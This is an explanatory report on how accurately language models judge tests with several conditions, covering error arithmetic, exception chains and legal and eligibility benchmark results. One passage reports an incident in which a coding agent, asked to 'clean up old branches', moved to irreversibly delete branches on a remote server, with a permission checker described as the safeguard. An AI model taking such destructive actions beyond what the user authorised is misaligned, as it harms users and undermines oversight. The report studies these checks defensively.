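# How Reliably Language Models Judge Compliance Tests with Several Conditions

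## What a test with several conditions asks of a model

Many decisions in law and administration depend on a test that a case passes only if it meets all of several conditions. For example, Nolo's *Elements (of a Case) Definition* lists four things that a plaintiff must prove to win a claim for breach of contract: a valid contract existed, the plaintiff did what it required, the defendant did not, and the plaintiff lost money as a result. Organisations have begun to use large language models for such decisions in compliance review, content moderation and the approval of AI agents' actions.

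A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

### One expense claim in three versions

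A company might pay an expense claim only if the claimant is an employee, the claim includes a receipt, the sum is under 200 euros, a manager approved the expense beforehand, and the claimant filed within 30 days of the expense, unless the claimant was on medical leave.

Each of the five requirements is a condition, meaning one requirement that a rule sets and that a reader can check on its own. (Lawyers say "element".) The policy as a whole is a conjunctive test: a claim meets it only by meeting all five. The medical-leave clause is an exception. It excuses late filing and touches nothing else, so an employee back from hospital still needs a receipt. With one letter for each fact (employee, receipt, sum, approval, time, medical leave), the policy comes to this:

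payable = E and R and S and A and (T or M)

The verdict is the model's final answer on whether the case meets the whole test. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a paper on auditing compliance systems, formally defines it as the output of a system that takes in a document and a rule and returns 1 for compliant or 0 for non-compliant.

Suppose Marta, an employee, buys a train ticket for 140 euros on 3 March, after her manager approved it on 27 February. She is on medical leave from 4 March to 10 April and files her claim with the receipt on 14 April. That is 42 days after the purchase, which is late, but the exception excuses the delay, so the company should pay. A model that rejects her claim makes a false fail, which means it judges that a case does not meet the test when the case meets every condition.

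If the other facts stayed the same but the manager approved the ticket on 5 March, two days after Marta bought it, the company should not pay, because the test requires approval beforehand. This is a near-miss case, one in which exactly one condition is unmet. It is tricky because the file does contain a genuine approval from the right person. A verdict that the company should pay would be a false pass, which means that the model finds the test met when at least one condition is not.

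The third version restores the February approval and removes the leave record from the file. The claim is 42 days old, and nothing in the file shows whether Marta was ill, on holiday or at her desk. The case is undecidable, meaning that the facts supplied do not settle whether a condition is met. The right response is to ask for the record or to defer (pass the case to a person or another system instead of deciding it), but a system that can return only 1 or 0 cannot do either.

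| Condition | Meets the test | Near-miss case | Undecidable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant is an employee | met | met | met |
| Claim includes a receipt | met | met | met |
| Sum under 200 euros | met (140) | met (140) | met (140) |
| Manager approved beforehand | met (27 February) | not met (5 March) | met (27 February) |
| Filed within 30 days, unless on medical leave | met (day 42, on leave) | met (day 42, on leave) | open (day 42, no leave record) |
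| Correct response | pay | do not pay | ask or defer |

A missing fact affects the verdict only when the claim meets all the other conditions. If the third claim also lacked a receipt, the company could refuse it without knowing what the leave record shows.

Exceptions can have exceptions. Suppose the company adds that medical leave does not excuse a claimant who filed other claims during the leave. The fifth condition is now an exception chain: file within 30 days, unless you were on medical leave, unless you filed other claims during that leave. If F stands for filing other claims during the leave, the bracket becomes (T or (M and not F)).

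### The steps of a correct verdict

To reach a correct verdict from the policy and the file, a model has to find every condition, determine how the conditions relate, match the facts to each one, identify which facts are missing, and combine the answers. It can fail at any of these steps separately.

A model errs in finding the conditions when it skips one, never checking it and in effect treating it as met. *Chain of Logic* (2024), a paper on prompting models to apply legal rules, gives an example using a rule about whether a court has authority over a defendant. The court has authority if the defendant lives in the state, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arose from those contacts. When prompted to break the rule into questions, the model wrote questions for two of these three elements but none about whether the contacts were sufficient. The paper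 also shows the reverse error, in which a model invents a condition. It ruled out the court's authority because the defendant planned to move to New York, though the rule does not mention future residence.

Dropping a condition from a conjunctive test makes the test easier to meet, so a skipped condition can cause a false pass but never a false fail. Overlooking the medical-leave exception makes the test harder, which would probably cause a false fail on Marta's late but excusable claim. Overlooking the exception to that exception makes the test easier again. Skipping a condition often doesn't change the verdict. For example, a model that never checks approvals will still be right about every claim that was approved in time.

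The second step, seeing how the conditions relate, can be hard even for trained judges. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court had to decide who may escape a mandatory minimum sentence under a provision for defendants who do "not have A, B, and C". A was more than four criminal history points, B a prior three-point offence, and C a prior two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer, facing at least 15 years, had two three-point offences but no two-point violent one. He fails the test if the provision sets three separate conditions, but passes if it excludes only people with all three items. The federal appeals courts had split four to three over which reading was correct.

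Two examples discussed in the opinion show that grammar could not settle the question. "Don't drink and drive", which Pulsifer's side put forward, forbids doing the two together. A hospital's instruction not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before a procedure, an example from the oral argument, forbids each of the three, so a patient who eats but does not smoke has still broken it. The six justices in the majority decided by looking at the content of the conditions. Anyone who meets B and C already has at least five points (three plus two) and therefore meets A, so A would be redundant on Pulsifer's reading. The majority held that the provision was a checklist of three conditions, and Pulsifer lost. Three justices dissented. A model given the same sentence must also choose between the two readings, and its output may not show that there was a choice.

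Getting this step wrong is a misread relation, and exception chains invite it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, use an invented statute on spacecraft crews. A pilot must have 500 flight hours and a licence (A), unless the pilot is 60 or older (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), but 1,000 flight hours override everything (D). The pilot meets the requirement if

A or (B and not C) or D

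A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D alone. If a reader attaches the last clause to the wrong place, so that 1,000 hours only restore the age exemption on orbital missions, the formula becomes A or (B and (D or not C)), and the same pilot fails.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) names two ways a model can misapply even a single exception. In an under-trigger, the model applies the default rule to a case that satisfies the exception's conditions, as when it refuses Marta for filing on day 42. In an over-trigger, the model applies the exception to a case that does not satisfy them, as when it excuses a colleague who filed on day 42 after a beach holiday.

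Matching facts to conditions is the step that looks most like ordinary reading, and a model can get the match wrong. For example, the approval of 5 March does not meet the condition "approved beforehand", and a ticket for exactly 200 euros does not meet the condition "under 200 euros". How strict a match must be is partly up to whoever sets up the system. In *RuleSafe-VL*, a set of test cases for content moderation (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts marked a condition as active only on evidence present in the case, and left it inactive if the evidence was absent, ambiguous or only inferred.

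The model must then identify any missing facts. If the file doesn't mention Marta's leave, the model may wrongly assume that the leave condition is met or that it isn't. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (2018) describes a useful approach to this step. A reader turns the rule into a list of follow-up questions, keeps track of whether the conditions are joined by "and" or "or", and works out which questions the conversation has already answered and which still need to be asked.

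Some institutions reach a decision even when a fact is missing. In a lawsuit the plaintiff has to prove each element, so an element without proof counts as unmet and the case ends. An expense office could adopt the same default, or it could ask the claimant for the missing fact. Both are defensible, but the model needs information about which one applies. The rule itself can also have a gap. The policy does not specify whether a single day of medical leave excuses a claim that is 12 days late, and no further fact about Marta would settle that, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide. *ContextAdapt* tests the two problems separately, with one kind of question for insufficient evidence and another for an ambiguous boundary.

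Last, the model has to combine its answers, and it can do so wrongly. If a rule has two conditions and the answers are yes and no, the verdict depends on whether "and" or "or" joins them. In another output that *Chain of Logic* prints, the model correctly found that the defendant lived in the state, which was enough by itself to give the court authority, but still concluded that the court had none. Unless the model wrote the formula down, it is hard to tell whether it misread how the conditions were related or read that correctly and then combined the answers wrongly. In a test that joins its conditions with "and", one wrong answer can make the verdict wrong, so the error rates of the separate checks compound.

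### Three uses

Compliance and eligibility review is the task most similar to the expense claim. The model receives a file and a rule and decides whether a payment, a product or a person qualifies. UK naturalisation, as Simpson and colleagues describe it, has the same structure as Marta's policy: an applicant must meet every requirement, but for some requirements an age exemption, a medical exemption or a waiver can replace the standard route. The new work requirement in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is another example. According to Henry, in *Catch up on Medicaid work requirements’ medical frailty exemption*, a person must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, at least half-time study, or a minimum monthly income, or else qualify for an exemption. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements*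 (2026) reports that the law obliges 44 states to apply the requirement by 1 January 2027 and exempts people who are "medically frail". A model might therefore have to decide whether a man who worked 60 hours last month and has a letter from a cardiologist keeps his coverage.

Some US states already use AI on benefit files. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for technology to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems.

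In content moderation, the model decides whether a post breaks a platform's policy. Lu and colleagues give the example of graphic imagery, which a platform may restrict when someone posts it for shock or encouragement but treat differently in news reporting, medical explanation or safety education. Under such a policy, a photograph of a man injured in a street attack breaks the rules if the caption mocks him, but probably not if it accompanies a news report. If the photograph has no caption, the case may be impossible to decide, because the purpose of the post is one of the conditions and nothing in the post reveals it.

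A permission checker is a model that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. It checks the action before it happens, often within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for a coding agent and gives a case from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The checker has to compare such an action with a list of block rules, then with exceptions to those rules, then with what the user authorised. The correct verdict here is to block, because the deletion was irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that this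 kind of checker is standard on most of the product's subscription plans.

### Which mistake does the harm

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on what the test defines. Under the expense policy, the Medicaid rule and the rules for an agent's actions, a case that meets the test is granted money, coverage or permission to act. A false pass therefore allows something forbidden, and a false fail withholds something the rule grants. A moderation policy like the one above instead defines a violation, so a post that meets the test is removed. A false pass then removes an allowed post, and a false fail leaves a forbidden one online.

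Whether ignoring an exception causes a false fail or a false pass depends on what the test establishes. A model that ignores the medical-leave exception produces a false fail, while one that ignores the news-reporting exception produces a false pass, because the test is for a violation and the exception means there was none. Both errors harm the person the exception was written for. Simpson and colleagues make this point about eligibility, where exemptions exist for people who cannot take the standard route and those people are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

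The size of the harm also varies. A false pass on Marta's late approval costs the company 140 euros, and the 200-euro condition caps the loss on any one claim unless the model skips that condition. Deleted branches may be impossible to recover, whereas after a needless block in Anthropic's design, the agent usually has to make one more attempt by another path. A person wrongly refused a benefit can go a month without money for food.

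The meaning of "false negative" depends on the question a system answers, so published error rates must be put in the same terms before they are compared. Simpson and colleagues ask whether a person is eligible, so a false negative is an eligible person refused, which is a false fail. Anthropic's checker decides whether to block an action, so a false negative is a dangerous action let through, which is a false pass if the test is whether the agent may act.

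## How accurate each condition check must be

A model can judge each condition fairly accurately and still get many verdicts wrong, because its errors accumulate across conditions. Let s be the chance that the model recognises a met condition as met, and t the chance that it recognises an unmet condition as unmet. Assume for now that s and t are the same for every condition and that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one condition doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

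A case passes a conjunctive test of k conditions only if the model answers "met" k times. If the case really meets them all, each answer is right with probability s, so

chance of a correct pass = s^k

A near-miss case passes only if the model gets the unmet condition wrong and the other k − 1 right:

chance of a false pass = (1 − t) × s^(k−1)

Suppose the expense policy grows to eight conditions, and the model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it is met. The model then approves 0.95^8 = 66% of the claims it should approve. It also approves a near-miss claim, which fails only one condition, with probability 0.05 × 0.95^7 = 3.5%. To judge 99% of compliant claims correctly, the model needs a per-condition accuracy s of 0.99^(1/8), or about 99.87%, which is about one error in 800 checks.

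*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same power formula to models that carry out long chains of steps. It also solves the formula for the length of the chain, which is ln(success rate wanted) / ln(accuracy per step). By this formula, a model with 99% accuracy per condition can handle only five conditions if it has to judge 95% of compliant cases correctly.

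Doctors use similar arithmetic when they require two positive tests before a diagnosis. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* multiplies the two sensitivities, as the first formula multiplies s. The comparison does not hold for false passes. Each extra medical test is another chance to clear a healthy patient, but a near-miss claim meets seven of its eight conditions, so only the check on the unmet condition can correctly reject it.

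### What skipping does to the figures

Suppose the model also skips each condition with probability 0.2 and treats skipped conditions as met. It then judges a met condition as met with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96, up from 0.95, and an unmet condition as met with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. It judges 0.96^8 = 72% of compliant cases correctly and passes 0.24 × 0.96^7 = 18% of near-miss cases.

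In a batch of 900 compliant and 100 near-miss claims, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 73%, but false passes grow fivefold, from 3.5 to 18. An office that tracked only accuracy would therefore prefer the model that skips. Paying every claim without checking it would score even higher, at 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 claims are compliant.

A model can also be too lenient even when it checks every condition. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. The model misjudged 4.72% of the items, close to the 5% assumed above, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. Under the formulas for eight conditions, a model with these error rates would correctly pass 99% of compliant cases and wrongly pass 10% of near-miss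 cases.

| | Checks all, 95% right | Same, but skips a fifth | Zhu's measured rates | Pays every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met condition judged met | 95% | 96% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Unmet condition judged met | 5% | 24% | 10.4% | 100% |
| False fails among 900 compliant claims | 303 | 251 | 7 | 0 |
| False passes among 100 near-miss claims | 3.5 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 73% | 98% | 90% |

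The models in the first and third columns both judge about 95% of individual conditions correctly on lists where roughly half the conditions are met, but their verdicts are very different. A per-condition accuracy figure is therefore of little use without separate values for s and t.

### Reading the cause from the errors

Independent errors mostly cause false fails. The model in the first column wrongly refuses 303 claims and wrongly pays three or four. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), which tests models on answer options joined by "and" or "or", also traces errors on "and" options to the model rejecting a part it should have accepted. The same problem occurs in clinical-trial matching, where a patient must satisfy a list of criteria. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) reports that requiring a 100% match often excludes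 patients who may still be eligible.

One remedy is to pass a patient unless the model judges that a criterion has failed, so that unresolved criteria don't exclude anyone. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a matching system that works this way. It calls a patient eligible if some set of values for the unresolved criteria would satisfy the trial's requirements, and it lists the values it assumed. But this rule deliberately passes patients with unresolved criteria, which a model that skips criteria does by accident, so it deserves the same suspicion until someone has counted its false passes.

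Frequent false passes need an explanation other than independent errors. A near-miss case can pass only if the model accepts the unmet condition, so the false-pass rate cannot exceed 1 − t, the rate at which the model accepts unmet conditions, whether or not errors are independent. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 5% of unmet conditions when asked about each one alone, but passes 18% of near-miss cases when it judges the whole test. It must be handling the conditions differently when it judges them together. Either it skips some of them, or it weighs them against each other, so that seven clearly met conditions make up for an unmet eighth.

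*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, reports both kinds of failure. Sometimes the model supplied the missing part from its own knowledge without saying so, and sometimes it noted a possible fault in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. If t is low even when the model is given each condition alone, as in Zhu's experiment, the checks themselves are lenient and need fixing first.

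### Why the test set needs near-miss cases

The skipping model's false-pass rate is 18% when one condition is unmet, 4.5% when two are, and 1.1% when three are, because the model must miss every unmet condition to pass a claim. A test set made up of claims that fail several conditions would therefore reveal little about skipping and make that model look safe.

Skipping raises overall accuracy only when near-miss cases make up less than 28.5% of the set. In an even split, skipping lowers accuracy from 81% to 77%, as one would want.

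Near-miss cases should also cover every condition, because a model may always skip one condition even if it never skips the others. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that the original grader in a benchmark for clinical AI agents caught 91% of the faults the researchers planted but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines account for 25 of the 85 errors, and Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each line.

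If a model skips a condition a fifth of the time, a test of 30 near-miss cases for that condition will produce at least one false pass more than 99% of the time. Showing that a system has a low false-pass rate takes far more cases. If it passes none of 300 near-miss cases, we can be 95% confident that its false-pass rate on such cases is below about 1%.

It helps to pair each near-miss case with a compliant twin that differs in one fact, such as Marta's ticket with the approval dated 27 February and again with 5 March. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses matched controls in this way to test whether models notice that a document is out of date. Its score is the rate of catches minus the rate of false alarms on the controls. A model that pays every claim or refuses every claim then scores zero. On this measure, the skipping model drops from 63 points to 54.

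Making such pairs by editing real files takes care, because a file that still contains a trace of approval isn't a near-miss case. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), 55 of 126 attempts to remove a single fact completely from clinical notes failed the paper's own checks, often because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

### Where independence fails

The formulas give 66% correct judgments on compliant cases and 3.5% false passes on near-miss cases, but they assume independent errors, and errors are rarely quite independent. With 95% accuracy on each of the eight conditions, the model could judge anywhere from 60% to 95% of compliant cases correctly, depending on how the errors overlap. The figure is 95% if the errors all fall on the same files and 60% if no two fall on the same file, since eight times 5% is 40%. False passes on near-miss cases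 could range from 0 to 5%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the product formula directly in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* They had models assess clinical trials using a questionnaire in which some questions apply only after certain earlier answers, and counted how often each model correctly treated a question as applicable or not. The best model did so for 98.88% of questions. For ten such questions, the formula predicts that 89.35% of assessments will contain no errors of this kind, and 88.99% contained none. Across the ten models, the prediction was within about three percentage points for nine and seven points too high for the other. These results are good support for the formula, but they cover only whether the models followed the questionnaire's branching, not whether their answers were true.

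The product formula fits writing tasks less closely. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing text under up to three constraints at once. With three, most models' pass rate was about a third of their rate with one, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. The formula predicts a steeper fall, to about a sixth for a model at 41% and a fortieth for a model at 16%. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports pooled results from 15 models given eight constraints at a time. They met about 41% of the individual constraints, and met all eight 5.7% of the time, where the formula predicts less than 0.1%. Much of that gap probably comes from pooling strong models with weak ones, since Vasileva found failures nearly independent within each model, so the formula should be used with the rates of a specific model rather than pooled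 rates.

Checks that share a prompt can also influence each other. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that when a model gives an essay several sub-scores in one call, its overall impression of the essay affects them all, and that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. If the same happens with compliance files, seven met conditions will make the model more lenient about the eighth, and t will be lower on near-miss cases than on files with many faults. That possibility is a reason to measure t on near-miss cases.

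The largest shortfalls occur when one step depends on the answer to the previous one. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single maths problems, so by the product formula it should have solved 68.5% of linked pairs, but it solved 35.1%. Two steps that each succeed 83% of the time must both succeed at least 66% of the time, however their errors overlap, so the linked steps must have been harder for the model than the single problems. An exception chain links its checks in a similar way, so per-condition rates measured on isolated questions may overstate a model's accuracy on the chain's checks. Sinha and colleagues also report that a model's earlier mistakes, left in its context, make later ones more likely, though this effect was largely absent in reasoning models.

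Repeating a check with the same model does not reliably correct its errors. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), a small model judged each message against each clause of one moderation prompt 100 times, and it was usually right every time or wrong every time. Adding other models has limited benefit because their errors overlap too. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent judges.

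### Separate targets for the two errors

Suppose a wrongly paid claim loses the company 140 euros and a wrongly refused one costs 20 euros in staff time to correct. On the batch of 1,000 claims, the model that checks everything makes errors that cost about 6,550 euros, nearly all of it from false fails. The skipping model's errors cost about 7,540 euros, despite its higher accuracy. Skipping would save money only if a false pass cost less than about 3.6 times as much as a false fail.

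The office sets its targets by deciding how much loss it will accept from each kind of error, then dividing that amount by the cost of one error and by the number of cases in which the error can occur. An allowance of 140 euros for each kind permits one false pass among the 100 near-miss claims, a rate of 1%, and seven false fails among the 900 compliant claims, a rate of 0.8%. Under the formulas, these rates require a t of about 99.0% and an s of about 99.90%. The requirement for s is ten times stricter because the model can go wrong on any of eight conditions in a compliant claim. If a false pass cost 14,000 euros instead, the same allowance would permit one in 10,000 near-miss claims, and t would need to be 99.99%.

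The calculation needs the share of claims that actually comply, and the office can't get that share directly from the model's verdicts. The model that checks everything passes only 60% of a batch in which 90% comply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this using the model's two error rates, which someone has to measure on labelled cases. Here the corrected share is (0.601 − 0.035) / (0.663 − 0.035) = 0.90.

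If the model also gives a trustworthy probability that a claim fails the test, the cut-off for approval can be based on the costs of a false rejection and a false approval. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the rule of approving a claim if its probability of failure is at most the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the two costs. For the expense office, that is 20/160, or 12.5%. People may disagree about the costs, particularly when a patient or claimant bears one of them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donor kidneys, reports the average cost of decisions for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, so readers can choose the ratio closest to their own.

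SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, measures the two sides separately. One error rate covers payments to households that received benefits, and another covers decisions to deny, suspend or end them. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of 6% or lower for the first and 1% for the second. The second goal is hard to reach, since USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the national rate for fiscal 2023 at 44.5%. That rate includes faulty notices and procedures, but the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, argues that states turn eligible people away because the federal government penalises payment errors but doesn't reward access.

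These rates are shares of the decisions made, not of the people eligible, and the two kinds of share can differ widely. In the batch of 1,000 claims, the model that checks everything refuses 34% of the compliant claims, but 76% of its refusals are wrong. Anyone setting a target has to specify which share it limits.

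## Accuracy on legal, eligibility and compliance rules

The expense office needs a model that judges each condition correctly at least 99% of the time. Researchers who test models on legal and eligibility rules rarely measure accuracy on each condition. They mostly count how often the final verdict is right, on cases they chose themselves, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the rules and cases were like.

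### LegalBench

LegalBench, a crowd-sourced collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, is a common reference point. On 13 October 2026, the top models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each with about 88.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon, with 88.3%. Progress at the top has been slow. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 87.03%.

Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts LegalBench, sorts the benchmark's tasks into six types, two of which apply a rule to facts. In a rule-conclusion task, the model determines the legal outcome. In a rule-application task, it explains its reasoning, and a person grades the explanation using a gradebook. The other four types are spotting the legal issue that a set of facts raises, recalling a rule, interpreting a legal text, and analysing legal arguments.

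More than half of the 162 tasks concern contract clauses, such as whether a clause caps liability or names a governing law. Many of these questions depend on a single condition, so a model can answer them well and still skip conditions in a longer test. Two models could therefore both score 88.5% overall but differ widely in accuracy on tests that require all of several conditions to be met.

Scores on individual tasks are more useful. Simpson and colleagues ran three models on nine LegalBench tasks, three of which have rules with several conditions. In the first of these, the model decides whether evidence is hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. In the second, it applies the rule used in *Chain of Logic* to decide whether a court has authority over a defendant (personal jurisdiction). In the third, it decides whether a loan agreement contains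 a "J.Crew blocker", a clause that stops a borrower from moving intellectual property to where its lenders can't claim it.

| Model | All of LegalBench (Vals AI) | Hearsay (47 cases) | Personal jurisdiction (25) | J.Crew blocker (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 74.5% | 96.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 92.6% |

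Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are three points apart on the whole collection but 37 points apart on the J.Crew task. The samples are small, and a single personal jurisdiction case changes the score on that task by four points, but the J.Crew gap comes from different answers to ten of 27 questions. The overall ranking is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two models for loan agreements.

The format of the prompt can also distort a LegalBench score. On a task about promises not to sue, Simpson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, and it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions. It scored 54% on the half of the cases set aside for the final test. When they removed the examples and kept the rule, the clause and the question, it scored 93% on the same cases.

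### Exception chains

The main experiment by Simpson and colleagues uses 225 cases from four domains. Two domains are real requirements for UK citizenship, knowledge of life in the UK (56 cases) and English language (43). The other two are the invented spacecraft statute (68) and an invented insurance policy for construction projects (58). Each model received the full text of the rule, a short generic instruction, and the facts as labelled fields, so the experiment tests whether a model can apply a rule but not whether it can find the facts in a messy file. Each model's verdict was its majority answer over three runs.

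The citizenship rules give applicants several ways to meet a requirement, but no long chains of conditions. An applicant meets the life-in-the-UK requirement by passing a test, being under 18, being 65 or over, having a medical exemption, or receiving an official's discretion. Every model tested on this requirement scored 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also answered all 43 English-language cases correctly, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano answered only 21 correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 92% could still plausibly get all 43 right.

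The spacecraft rule described earlier is harder. A pilot can qualify by any of three routes: 500 flight hours and a licence (A), being 60 or older on a mission that is not orbital (B and not C), or 1,000 flight hours (D). A reader has to check each route separately. All three pilots below qualify, and the last three columns show how many times out of three each model gave that answer in March 2026.

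| Pilot | A | B and not C | D | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 years old, 1,000 hours, no licence | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | no | no | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | yes | no | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 gave the right verdict on 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases (90%), and all seven errors were fail verdicts on cases that should have passed. Running those seven cases ten times each produced no correct answers, so a majority vote over the runs would not have helped.

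Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns in such errors. In "exemption anchoring", the model finds that the applicant fails the standard route and then gives too little weight to the exemptions. With the 59-year-old, the model seems to stop at the missing licence, even though 1,000 hours are enough. In "exception chain collapse", the model nests the exceptions wrongly. For example, it might apply the 1,000-hour override only to pilots old enough for the age exemption.

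That misreading would explain why Opus 4.6 rejected the pilots aged 59 and 22, but not why it rejected the 60-year-old, who has a licence and 999 hours and so qualifies by the standard route. The orbital mission cancels her age exemption, but she doesn't need it. The model may have treated the loss of an exemption as a disqualification. Tests of exception chains should therefore include people who lose an exemption but still qualify by another route.

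The insurance policy has a longer chain of exceptions. It never pays for repairing the defective part, but it pays for damage that the defect causes to other property. It does not normally pay for damage done in order to reach the defect ("access damage"). If the project is worth at least £100 million, it does pay for access damage, except when the defect was in the design. If the project is worth at least £500 million, it pays for access damage even then. In March, GPT-5.4 got 56 of the 58 insurance cases right. In one of its two errors, it refused a claim for access damage from a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million, although it accepted the same claim at £800 million.

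### A prompt that made things worse

Simpson and colleagues tried to correct this mistake with a second prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and watch for chains of exceptions. With this prompt, Opus 4.6's false fails on the spacecraft cases fell from seven to four, but its false passes rose from zero to 20, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. It accepted pilots with 499 hours, pilots with expired medical certificates, and older pilots on orbital missions, for whom the rule expressly cancels the age exemption. GPT-5.4 got only one fewer case right with the second prompt.

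On this mix of cases, the new prompt would be worth using only if a false fail did more than about seven times as much harm as a false pass. An agency might choose it if a false fail would deny someone citizenship and a caseworker checked every approval anyway. For the expense office, where a false pass costs 140 euros and a false fail costs 20, the new prompt would raise the total cost of errors from 140 to 2,880 euros.

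The result comes from one prompt and one set of cases, so prompting might still help. Simpson and colleagues planned a comparison of three other prompts, including one that has the model evaluate each route separately, but had not run it by July 2026. The experiment shows why a prompt change needs testing on cases that should fail as well as on the cases it was written to fix.

### Scores that moved in a month

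In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the same prompt, test software and model names. They also added Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more insurance cases.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not tested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
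| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

Sonnet's loss of two cases could be chance, but Opus 4.6 failed 70 consecutive times in March, and its improvement since then is too large to be chance. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model changed while its name stayed the same. If so, an office that had tested Opus 4.6 in March would have had an out-of-date accuracy figure by April, without any notice from the supplier. This change improved accuracy, but a later one could reduce it. A third model, GPT-5.3, could not be retested because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

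The test software can also produce false results. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on a set of insurance chains because the software cut off some of the model's answers and counted them as wrong. The corrected score is 7. The paper also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did much worse at low reasoning effort. The original test gave 7 out of 11, but a rerun with full logging gave 11, and no saved script could reproduce the earlier score.

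Because the leading models were now solving nearly all the original cases, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases and tested three models on them. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18.

All three configurations that made errors failed the same case, a claim for access damage on a £200 million project where the damage did not result from the defective part failing. The project was large enough to qualify under the clause that restores cover for access damage, and the models approved the claim. But an earlier clause had already excluded it, so the later clause did not apply. These errors were false passes, whereas every error in the March baseline was a false fail. GPT-5.4 produced no extended reasoning at its default setting but worked through the case at the low-effort setting, which probably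 explains why only the low-effort configuration got it right.

All three authors work for Aethis, whose competing product uses a model to turn a rule into logic and a conventional program to apply it. This gives them a commercial interest in showing that models make errors and change without notice. They also wrote the test cases. An immigration solicitor among them wrote the citizenship cases, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance professional has checked those cases. The authors designed 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so 90% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary applications.

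The product's perfect score of 225 needs particular caution because the answer key is the same set of formal rules that the product runs. The LegalBench results are a fairer comparison. On six randomly drawn tasks, the product had no statistically significant lead over Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. In the paper's favour, the cases and results are public, including the April figures that weaken its original argument. The individual errors are easy to check by hand and are the most useful part of the study for anyone writing test cases.

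### Errors that remain in stronger systems

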